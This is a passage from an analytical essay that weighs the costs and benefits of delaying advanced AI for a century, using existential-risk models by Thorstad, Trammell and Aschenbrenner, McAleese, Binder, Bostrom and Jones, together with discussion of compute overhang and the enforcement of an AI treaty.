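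Now suppose that somebody could cut this century's risk by a fraction *f*. This would raise the chance of surviving the century by *f* × *r*. If humanity did survive, it could expect a future worth *v*/*r*, counting the present century. Multiplying the two gives

*f* × *r* × *v*/*r* = *f* × *v*.

Halving the risk is worth half a century of human life whether the risk is 20 per cent or 2 per cent, because when the risk is higher there is more of it to remove but less future to save. If an effort instead removes a fixed number of percentage points, it is worth less when the risk is higher. Removing a tenth of a percentage point is worth half a century when the risk is 0.2 per cent, but only a two-hundredth of a century when it is 20 per cent.

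Thorstad tries several changes to the model. If later centuries are worth more than earlier ones, reducing risk becomes more valuable, but it is still worth less when the risk is high. Even an action that cut the risk from 20 to 18 per cent in *every* future century would be worth only five-ninths of the value of one century.

A time of perils changes the result. Suppose the risk stays at *r* for *N* centuries, including this one, and then falls permanently to *q*. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is now worth

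*f* × *v* × [1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*] + *f* × *r* × (1 − *r*)^(*N*−1) × *V*,

where *V* = *v* × (1 − *q*)/*q* is the value of the future once the danger has passed. The first term is never more than *f* × *v*. The second is the extra chance of reaching safety multiplied by the value of being safe, and it can be enormous. *High risk, low reward*, a later version of the paper, gives the following values for cutting a 20 per cent risk by a tenth. The unit is the value of one century.

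| Length of the dangerous period | Risk falls to 1% | Risk falls to 0.1% | Risk falls to 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 26.9 |
| 20 centuries | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If the risk never fell, the same effort would be worth 0.1. So reducing risk now has astronomical value only if the danger ends soon and the risk afterwards is very low. For example, someone with a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of one weekend has good reason to spend heavily on surviving it. If they faced the same daily risk for a year, they would almost certainly die whatever they spent, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

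Advanced AI is one of the main things people expect to end the danger. Bostrom, for example, has suggested that superintelligence might put civilisation under a single authority able to manage every other risk. *High risk, low reward* sets this possibility aside in a footnote, on the grounds that it raises too many questions about AI for one paper. The remaining arguments that the danger will end are the ones that would still apply in a world without advanced AI, and Thorstad finds them too weak. If he is right, such a world might stay dangerous for as long as it lacked advanced AI.

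### Growing wiser, or spreading to other planets

People who think the risk is high usually blame powerful new technology. Thorstad points out that future technology will probably be even more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that risk will rise. Anyone who expects risk to fall needs a reason to think that humanity will learn to control what it invents.

Sagan and Ord both hope that humanity will become wiser. Ord compares it to an adolescent who may acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad replies that neither explains why this should happen soon, or how it would reduce risk enough. Reducing risk from 20 per cent a century to 0.1 per cent means cutting it two-hundredfold.

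Thorstad tests the idea of unity with a rough calculation. A world government would have only twenty times as much reason to reduce existential risk as a country with 5 per cent of the world's people, slightly more than the United States has. That seems too narrow a measure of what unity could do, because a united world would also have no rival armies to aim nuclear weapons at one another, whatever it spent on safety. But such a world is not in prospect, and Thorstad's main complaint, that nobody has shown how to get there, still stands.

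Patience has similar problems. Some governments have appointed commissioners or citizens' assemblies to speak for future generations, and these have drawn more attention to climate change. But voters might well reject a government that made large sacrifices for people who will live thousands of years from now.

Sagan also thought that every surviving civilisation must eventually settle in space, because a single disaster could then no longer destroy it. An asteroid, for example, is very unlikely to hit two planets in quick succession. But by Ord's estimates, natural disasters account for hardly any of the risk. Thorstad doubts that a colony on Mars would be safe from a hostile superintelligence, or from terrorists determined to spread a disease there. Without advanced AI, there would be no superintelligence to fear. Terrorists are also less of a threat than he suggests, because the journey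 takes months and most diseases would cause symptoms on the way. It would be harder to make the colony able to survive without supplies from Earth, which could easily take more than a century.

Humans have existed for about 300,000 years, and for almost all of that time the risk of extinction must have been very low, or they would not have survived. A fall in risk would therefore return it to its normal level, but for different reasons. For most of history, people were safe from nuclear war because nobody knew how to make the weapons, and that knowledge is very unlikely to disappear.

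### Growing richer

The most developed argument that risk could fall comes from economics. As countries grow richer, pollution often rises at first and then falls, because people who already have plenty care less about consuming more and become willing to pay for clean air. Economists call this pattern an environmental Kuznets curve. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue that existential risk could follow the same curve.

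They describe risk by a *hazard rate*, δ, which is the chance of existential catastrophe per year at a given moment. The chance of surviving for good is

exp(−*X*),

where *X* is the sum of the hazard over all future time. This is above zero only if *X* is finite. A constant hazard, however small, adds up without limit, so catastrophe comes eventually. A hazard that shrinks in proportion to 1/*t*, where *t* is time, also adds up without limit. One that shrinks in proportion to 1/*t*² does not.

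In the model, *A* is the most that people could consume with the technology they have, and *x* is the share that they do consume. They give up the rest for safety, either by paying for things such as disease monitoring or by banning profitable but dangerous activities. The hazard is

δ = *k* × *A*^α × *x*^β, with β > α > 0 and β > 1,

where *k* is a constant. Better technology makes the world more dangerous unless people respond. With α = 1 and β = 2, doubling *A* while *x* stays the same doubles the hazard. But if people keep consuming only what they did before and spend all the new wealth on safety, *x* halves. The hazard is then 2 × (1/2)², or half what it was. The condition β > α ensures that people can always buy more safety in this way.

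A planner chooses *x* each year to give people the best expected future, while giving less weight to later years. The number γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much. If γ is 1.5, it is worth about a third as much. Once some sacrifice for safety is worthwhile, the best choice satisfies

*C*^(1−γ) = β × δ × *W*,

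where *C* is consumption (*A* × *x*) and *W* is the value of civilisation's future. The left side is the benefit of consuming slightly more, and the right side is the harm from the extra risk.

In this model, humanity has a chance of surviving for good only if γ is greater than 1. In that case, the left side shrinks towards zero as people grow richer. *W* levels off, so the hazard has to shrink to keep the two sides equal, and it shrinks fast enough to make long-run survival possible. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard falls in proportion to 1/*t*, which is too slow, and if γ is below 1, it never approaches zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a γ of 1.5, a common estimate in economics.

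One illustration of the model assumes growth of 2 per cent a year and a present hazard of about 0.1 per cent a year. If it stayed constant, that hazard would come to nearly 10 per cent a century, close to the higher figure for Ord's dangers other than AI. In this example, the hazard rises until about 2050 and then declines, and humanity has about a 65 per cent chance of surviving for good.

Continued growth and a sensible response to danger would be enough to end this time of perils, without wisdom, space travel or advanced AI. Growth could even slow to a rate of 6/*t* after *t* years, which is 0.6 per cent in the thousandth year, and the hazard would still fall fast enough, given the same values for the other quantities. A century without advanced AI could easily meet that condition.

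The sacrifice would be large, however. In the 2 per cent example, the share of possible consumption that people keep falls in the long run by 1.2 per cent a year, halving about every 58 years. Their consumption still grows by 0.8 per cent a year, but eventually most of what the economy could produce goes to safety. Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million on reducing existential risk in 2020. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this leaves out a lot, such as the cost of regulations, but the real figure was surely a tiny share of world output.

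### Thorstad's objections and the reply

Thorstad considers this among the best arguments for the time of perils, but he criticised an earlier version that Aschenbrenner wrote alone in 2020. In that version, the hazard rose with consumption and fell with spending on safety. Thorstad objected that consumption is the wrong thing to blame. Burning more fuel worsens climate change, but people who fear engineered diseases worry about what scientists know how to do, and lower consumption would not reduce that danger.

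He also doubted that research can always make us safer, since safety technology may be dangerous too. For example, a system that could push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it, so Ord and others think that research on deflecting asteroids could do more harm than good.

His third objection was that the model assumes the best possible policy. Safety from extinction benefits every country, so each would like the others to pay for it. Politicians also face elections long before most of the benefits arrive.

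Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply in a footnote that their new model withstands Thorstad's criticism. They are right about the first objection, because the hazard now rises directly with technology. The second still applies in another form, as a doubt about whether β > α. If every protective invention created as much danger as it removed, people could make themselves safer only by consuming less and less, and in the model catastrophe would be certain unless consumption fell to zero.

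They largely accept the point about policy, saying that bad policy could weaken or reverse their conclusions. They cite work by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley arguing that governments now do much less about existential risk than they should. Their equations give a rough estimate of how much this matters. Suppose governments acted as if the future were worth a twentieth of its true value, as a country with 5 per cent of the world's people might if it ignored everyone else. The turning point would come roughly a century later, the hazard would peak at around ten times its level in the original example, and the chance of surviving for good would drop from 65 per cent to a few per cent.

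So wealth might end the danger without AI, but only if governments cooperate far better than they do now. The economic argument therefore depends on the hope for greater unity that Thorstad found too vague.

### Whether standing still is dangerous

If wealth brings safety, an end to economic growth could be dangerous. In *The Risks of Stagnation (Article for Works in Progress)*, Aschenbrenner argues that humanity may be advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to care sufficiently about safety. In his view, if growth stopped now, humanity would stay in that position until a nuclear war or an environmental disaster destroyed it.

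MacAskill makes a similar case in *What We Owe the Future*. A summary of his chapter on stagnation by the video channel A Happier World gives the example of a world stuck forever with 1920s technology, which would eventually have run out of fossil fuels and collapsed. A world stuck with 2020s technology would face nuclear weapons and engineered pandemics, and a disaster would become more likely the longer it remained stuck.

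Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that if technology determines the hazard, a civilisation that stops at any level of technology faces a constant hazard forever and so cannot survive indefinitely. A faster-growing civilisation spends less time at each dangerous level. They imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. People would be safer for a while, but would then have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again. If such shocks happened often enough, one of the standoffs would presumably end in war.

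The opposite view is that danger comes mainly from *inventing* things. Bostrom compares research to drawing balls from an urn, one of which may destroy whoever draws it. On this view, stopping research avoids that danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider a case in which the hazard depends on how fast technology advances. Complete stagnation is then the safest path, because it reduces the hazard to zero.

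Both kinds of danger are real, and which matters more depends on how far ahead one looks. Suppose, to invent some figures, that existing technology carries a 1 per cent risk each century and the search for new technology adds 5 per cent. If research went on for three centuries and then made the world completely safe, humanity would have an 83 per cent chance of surviving for good. If research stopped today, the chance of survival would be 99 per cent after one century and 90 per cent after ten. It would drop below 83 per cent only after about 18 centuries, so stopping would improve humanity's chances of surviving until then but reduce its chances of surviving longer.

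Other research could continue without advanced AI. If biology kept advancing, people would go on inventing dangerous things, though perhaps more slowly than AI would have. Even if discovery stopped completely, the danger would grow as existing methods spread. Ord notes that the latest techniques in biology soon become available to people with less skill and simpler equipment. A method that only ten laboratories could use in 2026 might be within reach of thousands of people by 2060.

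Governments could also support vaccines while discouraging work that makes pathogens easier to engineer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say this may well reduce pandemic risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research. Ord is hopeful about several protective technologies that are hard to misuse. Genetic sequencing of waste water could reveal an unknown virus before anyone feels ill, and better filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light could clean the air in offices and schools. These would work against new diseases as well as familiar ones, and none of them needs advanced AI.

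## Whether going without advanced AI lowers total risk

Going without advanced AI avoids the transition risk of superintelligence but prolongs exposure to background risk. Over a single century, the two risks look similar, since AI accounts for roughly half of the total in each set of estimates in the previous section. If a successful launch of superintelligence immediately removed every other danger, building it would be about as risky as going without it. But the estimates for AI already allow for decades of safety research and for the chance that nobody builds superintelligence. Launching one today would presumably be more dangerous than the estimates indicate, so the timing of a launch also matters.

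### What a year of delay buys

In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, Stephen McAleese compared the risk that each year of delay would remove with the risk it would add. He guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of safety research would lower this by about one percentage point. Using Ord's figures, he put the background risk from nature, nuclear war and environmental damage at about 0.003 per cent a year. On these estimates, a year of delay would remove about 300 times as much risk as it added. At that background rate, a thousand years of waiting would add only about 3 per cent.

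However, most of Ord's risk from causes other than AI comes from technologies that people are still developing or have yet to imagine. McAleese treats these as further transition risks and puts their total at about 8 per cent this century. Spread evenly, that is 0.08 per cent a year, which is still only a twelfth of the AI risk that a year of safety research would remove. But that reduction cannot continue indefinitely, because AI risk that starts at 50 per cent and falls by one point a year reaches zero after 50 years, and progress would probably slow well before then. His figures therefore support delaying advanced AI by some decades much better than going without it for several centuries, which he thinks would probably be unwise.

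The order in which technologies arrive also matters. If superintelligence came first and went well, it might make later inventions safe. If it came after them, humanity would have to survive those inventions and then superintelligence. Suppose superintelligence would carry a 20 per cent risk if it came first, and the other inventions would carry an 8 per cent risk if people had to handle them without it. Putting the other inventions first would be better only if the risk from superintelligence fell below 13 per cent by the time it arrived.

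McAleese would rather avoid this choice by slowing all dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. He also suggests that genetically enhanced researchers could make a delay more useful, because making superintelligence safe may take more foresight than people now have, whereas trial and error might be enough to build it.

### The best time to launch

Bostrom cites a minimal model by Binder, from 2021, that turns this comparison into a best launch date. Let *d* be the background risk of extinction each year. Let *p* be the chance that superintelligence causes extinction when somebody launches it. Safety research makes *p* fall at a steady rate *k* from its present value, *p*₀, so that after *T* years

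*p* = *p*₀ × exp(−*kT*).

If the launch succeeds, all danger ends. The chance that humanity survives the wait and then the launch is

exp(−*dT*) × (1 − *p*).

Waiting another year lowers the first factor by a proportion *d*. It also reduces *p* by *k* × *p*, which raises the second factor by a proportion *k* × *p* / (1 − *p*). Waiting is worthwhile as long as the gain is larger than the loss. The two are equal when

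*p* = *d* / (*k* + *d*),

so humanity should launch once the AI risk has fallen to that level.

Suppose the AI risk is 20 per cent today and falls by 2 per cent of its value each year, halving about every 35 years. With a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year, the best time to launch is after about 72 years, when the AI risk has fallen to 4.8 per cent. With a background risk of 0.5 per cent a year, it is best to launch at once.

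| Background risk per year | Best delay | AI risk at launch | Chance of surviving both | How long never launching beats launching at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | none | 20% | 80% | 45 years |
| 0.1% | 72 years | 4.8% | 89% | 223 years |
| 0.03% | 130 years | 1.5% | 95% | 744 years |
| 0.006% | 210 years | 0.3% | 98% | 3,700 years |

The last three rows roughly match the non-AI risks in the earlier estimates, which were 9, 3 and 0.6 per cent per century. In two of these rows, the best delay is longer than a century. Even in the 0.1 per cent row, waiting 100 years gives an 88 per cent chance of survival, close to the best possible 89 per cent. So on these assumptions, a century without advanced AI would lower total risk if people used the time to make AI safer and then built it.

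In the last column, giving up superintelligence for good gives humanity a higher chance of survival at first, because launching at once immediately lowers that chance to 80 per cent. But a constant background risk accumulates, so the chance of surviving without superintelligence eventually falls below 80 per cent and then towards zero. If there is no other way to escape that risk, any launch that might succeed is better than never launching, however dangerous it is.

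### What this result depends on

In the model, safety research keeps making progress throughout the wait. If progress stopped after 20 years, the AI risk would fall only from 20 to 13 per cent. With a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year, waiting a century would then give a 78 per cent chance of survival, slightly worse than the 80 per cent from launching at once.

Safety research may progress slowly while advanced AI does not exist because, as Bostrom points out, researchers would not know what design they had to make safe. Once they had a finished system, they could test it in confinement and use it to help with the research. In several of his examples, the AI risk falls at a yearly rate of 70 per cent for the first four months of testing, and then by 25 per cent over the next year. Those 16 months would cut the risk by nearly half, as much as 32 years of progress at 2 per cent a year.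 These rates are guesses, but if they are even roughly right, it would be better to pause after building the system than to spend decades preparing for one. That pause would be harder to keep, however, because anyone who controlled the finished system could launch it early.

The background risk may not stay constant either. In an illustration by Trammell and Aschenbrenner, growing wealth gave humanity a 65 per cent chance of surviving permanently without AI. If launching AI ended all other danger, it would improve those odds at a 20 per cent risk but not at a 40 per cent risk. Trying to hold AI back could instead raise the background risk. Bostrom mentions secret military programmes, conflict over suspected cheating, and an enforcement agency that becomes oppressive. If these dangers added 0.1 percentage points to the 0.1 per cent annual risk in the main example, the best delay would fall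 from 72 years to 39.

Whoever decides when to launch may use their own risk figures instead of humanity's. A government that saw a 1 per cent chance each year of being destroyed in a war might count that as its background risk. If it expected superintelligence to protect it, it would launch as soon as the AI risk was below a third. In the main example it would not wait at all, although the best delay for humanity is 72 years.

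### Whether success would end the other dangers

The strongest assumption is that a successful launch removes the background risk. McAleese argues that this follows from the meaning of "aligned superintelligence", because an aligned system would not be a danger itself, and one that much more capable than humans could eliminate every other danger.

This argument does not show that a superintelligence able to remove a danger would actually remove it. A superintelligence might design a defence against every possible virus, but somebody would still have to install it in countries that did not trust the superintelligence's owner. Rival governments might use nuclear weapons before the superintelligence could disarm them. If several governments each had a superintelligence that obeyed them, they could still go to war. Bostrom claims more cautiously in his 2026 paper that aligned superintelligence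 could advise leaders on large decisions, help them avoid war and counter new bioweapons. That would reduce the background risk but not necessarily end it.

If success removed only half of the background risk, waiting would do half as much harm. In the main example, the delay that maximises humanity's chance of surviving to some distant date would rise from 72 to 105 years.

Alignment also doesn't settle whose wishes the AI would follow. One reader of Bostrom's paper argued that people who controlled an obedient superintelligence might use it to rule everyone else for ever. That would be an existential catastrophe too, so *p* should include it even if the AI did exactly what its owners wanted.

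The model also leaves out the period between advanced AI and superintelligence. Systems that could do expert work but not yet prevent a pandemic or a war might raise the background risk for a while. Bostrom lists new bioweapons, swarms of autonomous drones and a major war over AI among the possible dangers of that period. He thinks if death rates changed sharply around then, they would more likely rise than fall.

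A superintelligence that far exceeded the best virologists and diplomats would surely help with pandemics and wars if its owners wanted it to. But the claim that it would end nearly all danger needs an argument about politics as well as intelligence, and McAleese's definition doesn't include one.

### What is best for people now alive

In a 2026 paper, Bostrom asks which choice would give people alive today the longest and best lives. He leaves out the interests of future generations, which greatly changes the answer. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from ageing and disease, which are a far bigger threat to any one person than human extinction.

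He begins by comparing an immediate launch with never launching. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that superintelligence would cure ageing, so that everyone had the same yearly chance of dying as a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent. They would then live for another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, it raises life expectancy when

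(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent.

That limit depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 per cent. It also depends on people valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. If they valued each year 3 per cent less than the one before, his equations would put the limit at about 44 per cent. It would rise again if life after the launch were also much better.

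His model of delay is much like the one above, except that the background risk is the chance that an average person dies in a given year. This is about 2.5 per cent, 25 times the risk in the main example. If safety improved by 2 per cent a year, then under his formula, launching at once would be best at any AI risk below about 54 per cent.

The next table shows some of the best delays he found when people value all years equally.

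| Yearly fall in AI risk | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% | Risk now 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | 14 years | 31 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years | 16 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |

(The published table has 14 years where this one has 31, but that appears to be a misprint, because his formula gives 31.)

The delays are short when safety improves quickly, because the risk soon becomes small. They are also short when safety improves very slowly and the risk is moderate, because most people would die before the launch became much safer. None of the delays comes close to a century unless people discount the future. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, an AI risk of 80 per cent that fell by 1 per cent a year would justify waiting 76 years, and a risk of 50 per cent that never fell would justify never launching.

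Bostrom recognises that people's interests differ. Someone of 85 has little to lose from an early launch and may not live to see a late one, whereas a healthy 20-year-old has time to wait. He argues that giving extra weight to the worst off, including the old and the sick, would make the best launch date earlier. He doesn't claim that any of this settles what governments should do.

### Objections to Bostrom's calculation

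One reader compared two offers. In the first, there is a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies and a 3 per cent chance that everyone lives for another 1,400 years. In the second, somebody kills 97 per cent of humanity for certain, and the rest live for another 1,400 years. Both give an average of 42 more years, so Bostrom's first model treats them as equally good and slightly better than the 40 years people can expect now. Most people would find the second offer monstrous, yet anyone who cares even a little about future generations should prefer it to the first, because it guarantees survivors who could have children.

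He replied that the model shows only when launching would raise life expectancy, not whether the risk is acceptable. He also said that killing people at random may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even when the numbers match. The second offer would also leave people with extremely unequal lives, which some would count against it.

These replies are reasonable, but they make the paper less useful for deciding what to do. If a gain in life expectancy doesn't make a risk acceptable, the 97 per cent limit is only a result about averages. In his abstract, he goes further and calls even high risks "often worth accepting". The problem also affects the models with delays. If the AI risk began at 50 per cent and fell by 5 per cent a year, then under his basic model it would be best to launch when the risk was still 32 per cent.

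Other readers objected that existing people care about what happens after they die, since they want their children to have good lives and most would be horrified if humanity ended with the present generation. Bostrom answered that the paper does discuss love for children and grandchildren, and that people's love for parents and grandparents is a consideration on the other side. He said he would not endorse this standpoint as the whole of morality, but thinks it should be part of a more complex view. He had planned to work out which date minimises existential risk, but left that out for length.

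He also argued that governments act more as if they served existing citizens than as if they served everyone who might ever live. That may be true, but someone can care much less about future people than living ones and still think extinction is far worse than eight billion separate deaths.

Even a modest concern for later generations lengthens the best delay. One reader recalculated the delays for people willing to give up 10 per cent of their life expectancy for those generations. In the case where AI risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, the best delay rose from 8 months to 11 years. The longer delay reduced life expectancy from 1,120 to 1,008 years and the chance of extinction at launch from about 19 to 6 per cent. People willing to give up half their life expectancy would wait at least 28 years in every case he considered.

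Another objection is that medicine might defeat ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom says that if people were confident that age-related decline would soon drop by 90 per cent, they might sensibly delay launching superintelligence by 50 years, because most of them could expect to be alive for it. Critics complained that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, and that the paper ignores cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope that later medicine can revive them.

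In reply, Bostrom agreed that progress in either ageing research or cryonics would be a good reason to wait longer, but he noted that ageing research has been slow and that hardly anyone signs up for cryonics. He added that a nuclear war or a collapse of order could kill most people alive today without ending humanity, so a long wait would have to be safe for them as well as for humanity as a whole. His argument for haste would be much weaker if treatments for ageing arrived by 2060, but treatments that arrived in 2110 would come too late for almost everyone he is trying to help.

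### When the reward is growth

The economist Charles Jones studied a similar choice in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). As Bostrom summarises it, AI speeds up economic growth but carries a constant risk of extinction each year it runs, and a planner decides how long to run it. The best choice depends heavily on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people consume more.

A simple version of the problem shows why. Another year of AI raises consumption by a proportion *g* for good, but brings a chance δ of losing everything. Let *v* be the value that people put on a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Running AI for another year is worthwhile when

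*g* > δ × *v*.

Suppose growth is 10 per cent a year, the danger is 1 per cent a year, and *v* starts at 6. The planner should stop once *v* reaches 10. As people grow richer, *v* rises because they gain less from further consumption and have more to lose by dying.

How fast *v* rises depends on γ, the previous section's measure of how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, *v* takes 40 years to reach 10, by which time people are 55 times richer and have run a 33 per cent risk of extinction. If γ is 2, it takes four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4 per cent. If the risk of extinction were greater than 1.7 per cent a year, the planner would never start.

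According to Bostrom, Jones also found that people should tolerate much more risk if AI lowers death rates. This helps explain why Bostrom's limits are so high. A person who is already rich gains little from doubling their income, but may still gain a lot from another 40 years of life. The case for accepting a large AI risk is therefore much weaker if AI makes people richer without lengthening their lives.

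### When the risk from AI is close to certain

If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that superintelligence built with present methods would almost certainly cause human extinction, background risk hardly affects the decision. In the simple timing model, launching at once is best only when the background risk is at least

*k* × *p*₀ / (1 − *p*₀).

The table uses the same 2 per cent rate of safety progress as before.

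| AI risk if launched now | Yearly background risk that would justify launching at once | Best delay if background risk is 0.1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1% | 2 years |
| 10% | 0.2% | 37 years |
| 20% | 0.5% | 72 years |
| 50% | 2% | 118 years |
| 99% | 198% | 152 years |

A hazard rate of 198 per cent a year would give humanity about an 86 per cent chance of dying out within twelve months. No credible estimate of the risk from nuclear war or engineered pandemics comes close to that. If advanced AI had a 99 per cent chance of causing catastrophe, launching it at once would fail even Bostrom's own test, which allows a risk of at most 97 per cent.

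Most of the disagreement about how long to wait is therefore about the size of the AI risk. Raising that risk from 5 to 50 per cent lengthens the best delay from 2 years to 118, with the same background risk in both rows. Two people who agree completely about nuclear war and pandemics could still reach opposite conclusions about building superintelligence soon if one puts the AI risk at 5 per cent and the other at 99 per cent.

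Bostrom notes that the treaty Yudkowsky and Soares propose has no time limit, but that they appear to favour building superintelligence after a very long delay. They suggest that genetically engineered geniuses could help to make it safe. In terms of the model, they expect ordinary researchers to make *p* fall too slowly, and hope that much more capable ones could raise *k*. If that hope failed, superintelligence would be nearly as dangerous after a century of waiting as it would be now.

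## Why the reason for the failure matters

Two worlds could both lack advanced AI in 2090, one because nobody can work out how to build it and the other because a treaty forbids it. They would face different dangers and have different ways out, but a model that only counts years of waiting would treat them as identical.

### How each kind of failure could end

A ban can end as soon as an important member leaves. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for instance, lets countries withdraw on three months' notice. A large country that left an AI treaty with its data centres intact could start training a forbidden model within weeks and might have advanced AI within a year. A technical plateau, by contrast, ends only when somebody makes the missing discovery, which governments can't produce on demand.

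A ban is less reliable than a plateau but easier to correct. A new president could abandon it while advanced AI was still just as dangerous. But governments could also lift it because researchers had learned to make advanced AI safe, or because a terrible pandemic had changed people's view of the risks. People on a plateau could not choose to develop advanced AI, even if they badly needed its help.

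Cappelen and colleagues say that a ban meant to protect humanity for thousands of years would have to be a self-sustaining equilibrium. A less stable ban might be enough for a century if governments kept repairing it.

The amount of warning before advanced AI arrived would also differ. After a 30-year plateau, people might reasonably expect another 30 years without it, but the missing idea could be published the next month. A stalled effort would give several years' notice, because somebody would first have to raise money and build factories. After an interruption that destroyed industry, there would probably be decades of notice.

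### What piles up in the meantime

The size of the overhang also depends on why the work stopped.

| | Computing power | Knowledge of how to build advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Keeps growing for other uses | Lacks at least one essential idea |
| Stalled effort | Grows slowly, if at all | Grows slowly, and some skills fade |
| Interruption | Shrinks as chips wear out | Survives in print, but practical skills die out |
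| Agreed restraint | Grows unless the treaty limits chips | Grows through permitted and secret research |

Suppose a treaty forbids large training runs but lets factories keep making chips for other purposes. The stock of chips grows by 10 per cent a year, and algorithms improve by 3 per cent a year through permitted research. After *n* years, a government that broke the treaty and took over the chips on its territory could use

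1.1^*n* × 1.03^*n*

times as much effective compute as at the start.

| Years under the treaty | Growth in available effective compute | Time needed at the pace of the mid-2020s |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.5-fold | 7 months |
| 40 | 150-fold | 2 years |
| 100 | 265,000-fold | 5 years |

The jump after a century would be about as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, but it could happen in a single training run, with no chance to study the models in between.

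An overhang could therefore make the eventual transition more dangerous, as *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* warns. Suppose 40 years of safety research under a ban reduced the risk posed by launching superintelligence from 20 to 9 per cent. If the ban collapsed and a government rushed to launch before its rivals, the risk might triple to 27 per cent. With these invented figures, the ban would still make the transition safer on average unless the chance of such a collapse exceeded 61 per cent.

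Research limits like those in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would slow the build-up. Closing chip factories would slow it further, but would also deprive hospitals and weather forecasters of better computers.

A plateau could end just as abruptly. If only one idea were missing, whoever found it in 2090 would have decades' worth of spare chips to run it on. There might be no inspectors to notice, because nobody would have seen a need for them.

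How quickly AI improves after a late arrival depends partly on what caused the delay. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, compares worlds in which AI can do all AI research by 2027, 2035 or 2045. It predicts slower progress after the later dates, partly because anything that makes improvements harder to find both delays that point and slows progress afterwards. This reasoning applies to a stalled effort or a plateau that researchers gradually overcome, but not to a ban, since a law can postpone the next step without making it any harder.

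Safety research would probably be more useful under a ban than on a plateau, because experiments on one type of AI may reveal little about another. Under a ban, researchers would have a fair idea of the design they had to make safe, since it would probably resemble the forbidden systems. On a plateau, they would have to guess. Forethought adds that current models may be unusually easy to make safe because they learn about human values from human writing. AI built with a method discovered in 2090 might not have this advantage.

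### The costs of enforcing a ban

Agreed restraint is the only one of the four reasons that requires enforcement. Its most obvious drawback is the loss of useful AI. A treaty can exempt narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans, but a system that could plan a whole vaccine programme might be general enough to fall under the ban.

Enforcement might also require surveillance and concentrated power. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Civilisation could not have survived for long, even if only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city. He hypothesises that continued technological progress will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means harm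 at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

In the semi-anarchic condition, governments cannot reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, and countries cannot reliably solve their shared problems. People also have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

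He describes an extreme remedy, the "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone would wear a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones, AI would scan the recordings for suspicious activity, and officers would investigate whatever it found. At $140 per person a year, the system would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. It would not obviously need advanced AI, so a ban on advanced AI might not prevent it.

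Inspecting a few hundred data centres would require far less surveillance than this. But if better algorithms eventually let people build dangerous AI on home computers, a ban might require surveillance similar to that needed for the bomb made of glass and metal.

Bostrom also describes the dangers of surveillance and global governance. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion or help an intolerant majority suppress everyone else. If a harmful ideology captured a world government, no other country would remain to show a better way. The forum essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* criticises him for offering surveillance and global governance as a cure-all, but a reader pointed out that he discusses these dangers himself. Bostrom does not say whether the protection would be worth the risk.

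In a 2008 Econlib post, the economist Bryan Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and then last for at least another thousand. Spread evenly, that is about 0.5 per cent a century. Although Caplan says he has never lost sleep over this risk, he fears that exaggerated warnings of doom could become the excuse for creating such a government, and that uniting the world against a danger may be worse than the danger itself.

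In an earlier Econlib post (2005), Caplan argued that totalitarian states have been fragile because they need new leaders who still believe in the system. But while freer countries exist, a totalitarian state has to expose its future leaders to outside ideas or fall dangerously behind its rivals. If he is right, a treaty between independent rivals is much less dangerous than a world government, because outside ideas and competition would remain.

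Caplan also warned against any technology that helps dictators solve the problem of succession. Advanced AI could be such a technology, since an obedient system might enforce a dead ruler's wishes forever. Any risk of tyranny from enforcing a ban on advanced AI must therefore be weighed against the risk of tyranny from building it.

### What people could learn from a ban

A worldwide ban would also be evidence about how well countries cooperate. Suppose that countries coordinate well in half of all possible worlds and badly in the other half. Where they coordinate well, the background risk from causes other than AI is 2 per cent a century and the chance of a ban is 30 per cent. Where they coordinate badly, the risk is 10 per cent and the chance of a ban is 3 per cent. Before learning anything more, people should put their background risk at 6 per cent, the average of the two.

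If their world then bans advanced AI, Bayes' rule gives the chance that it coordinates well:

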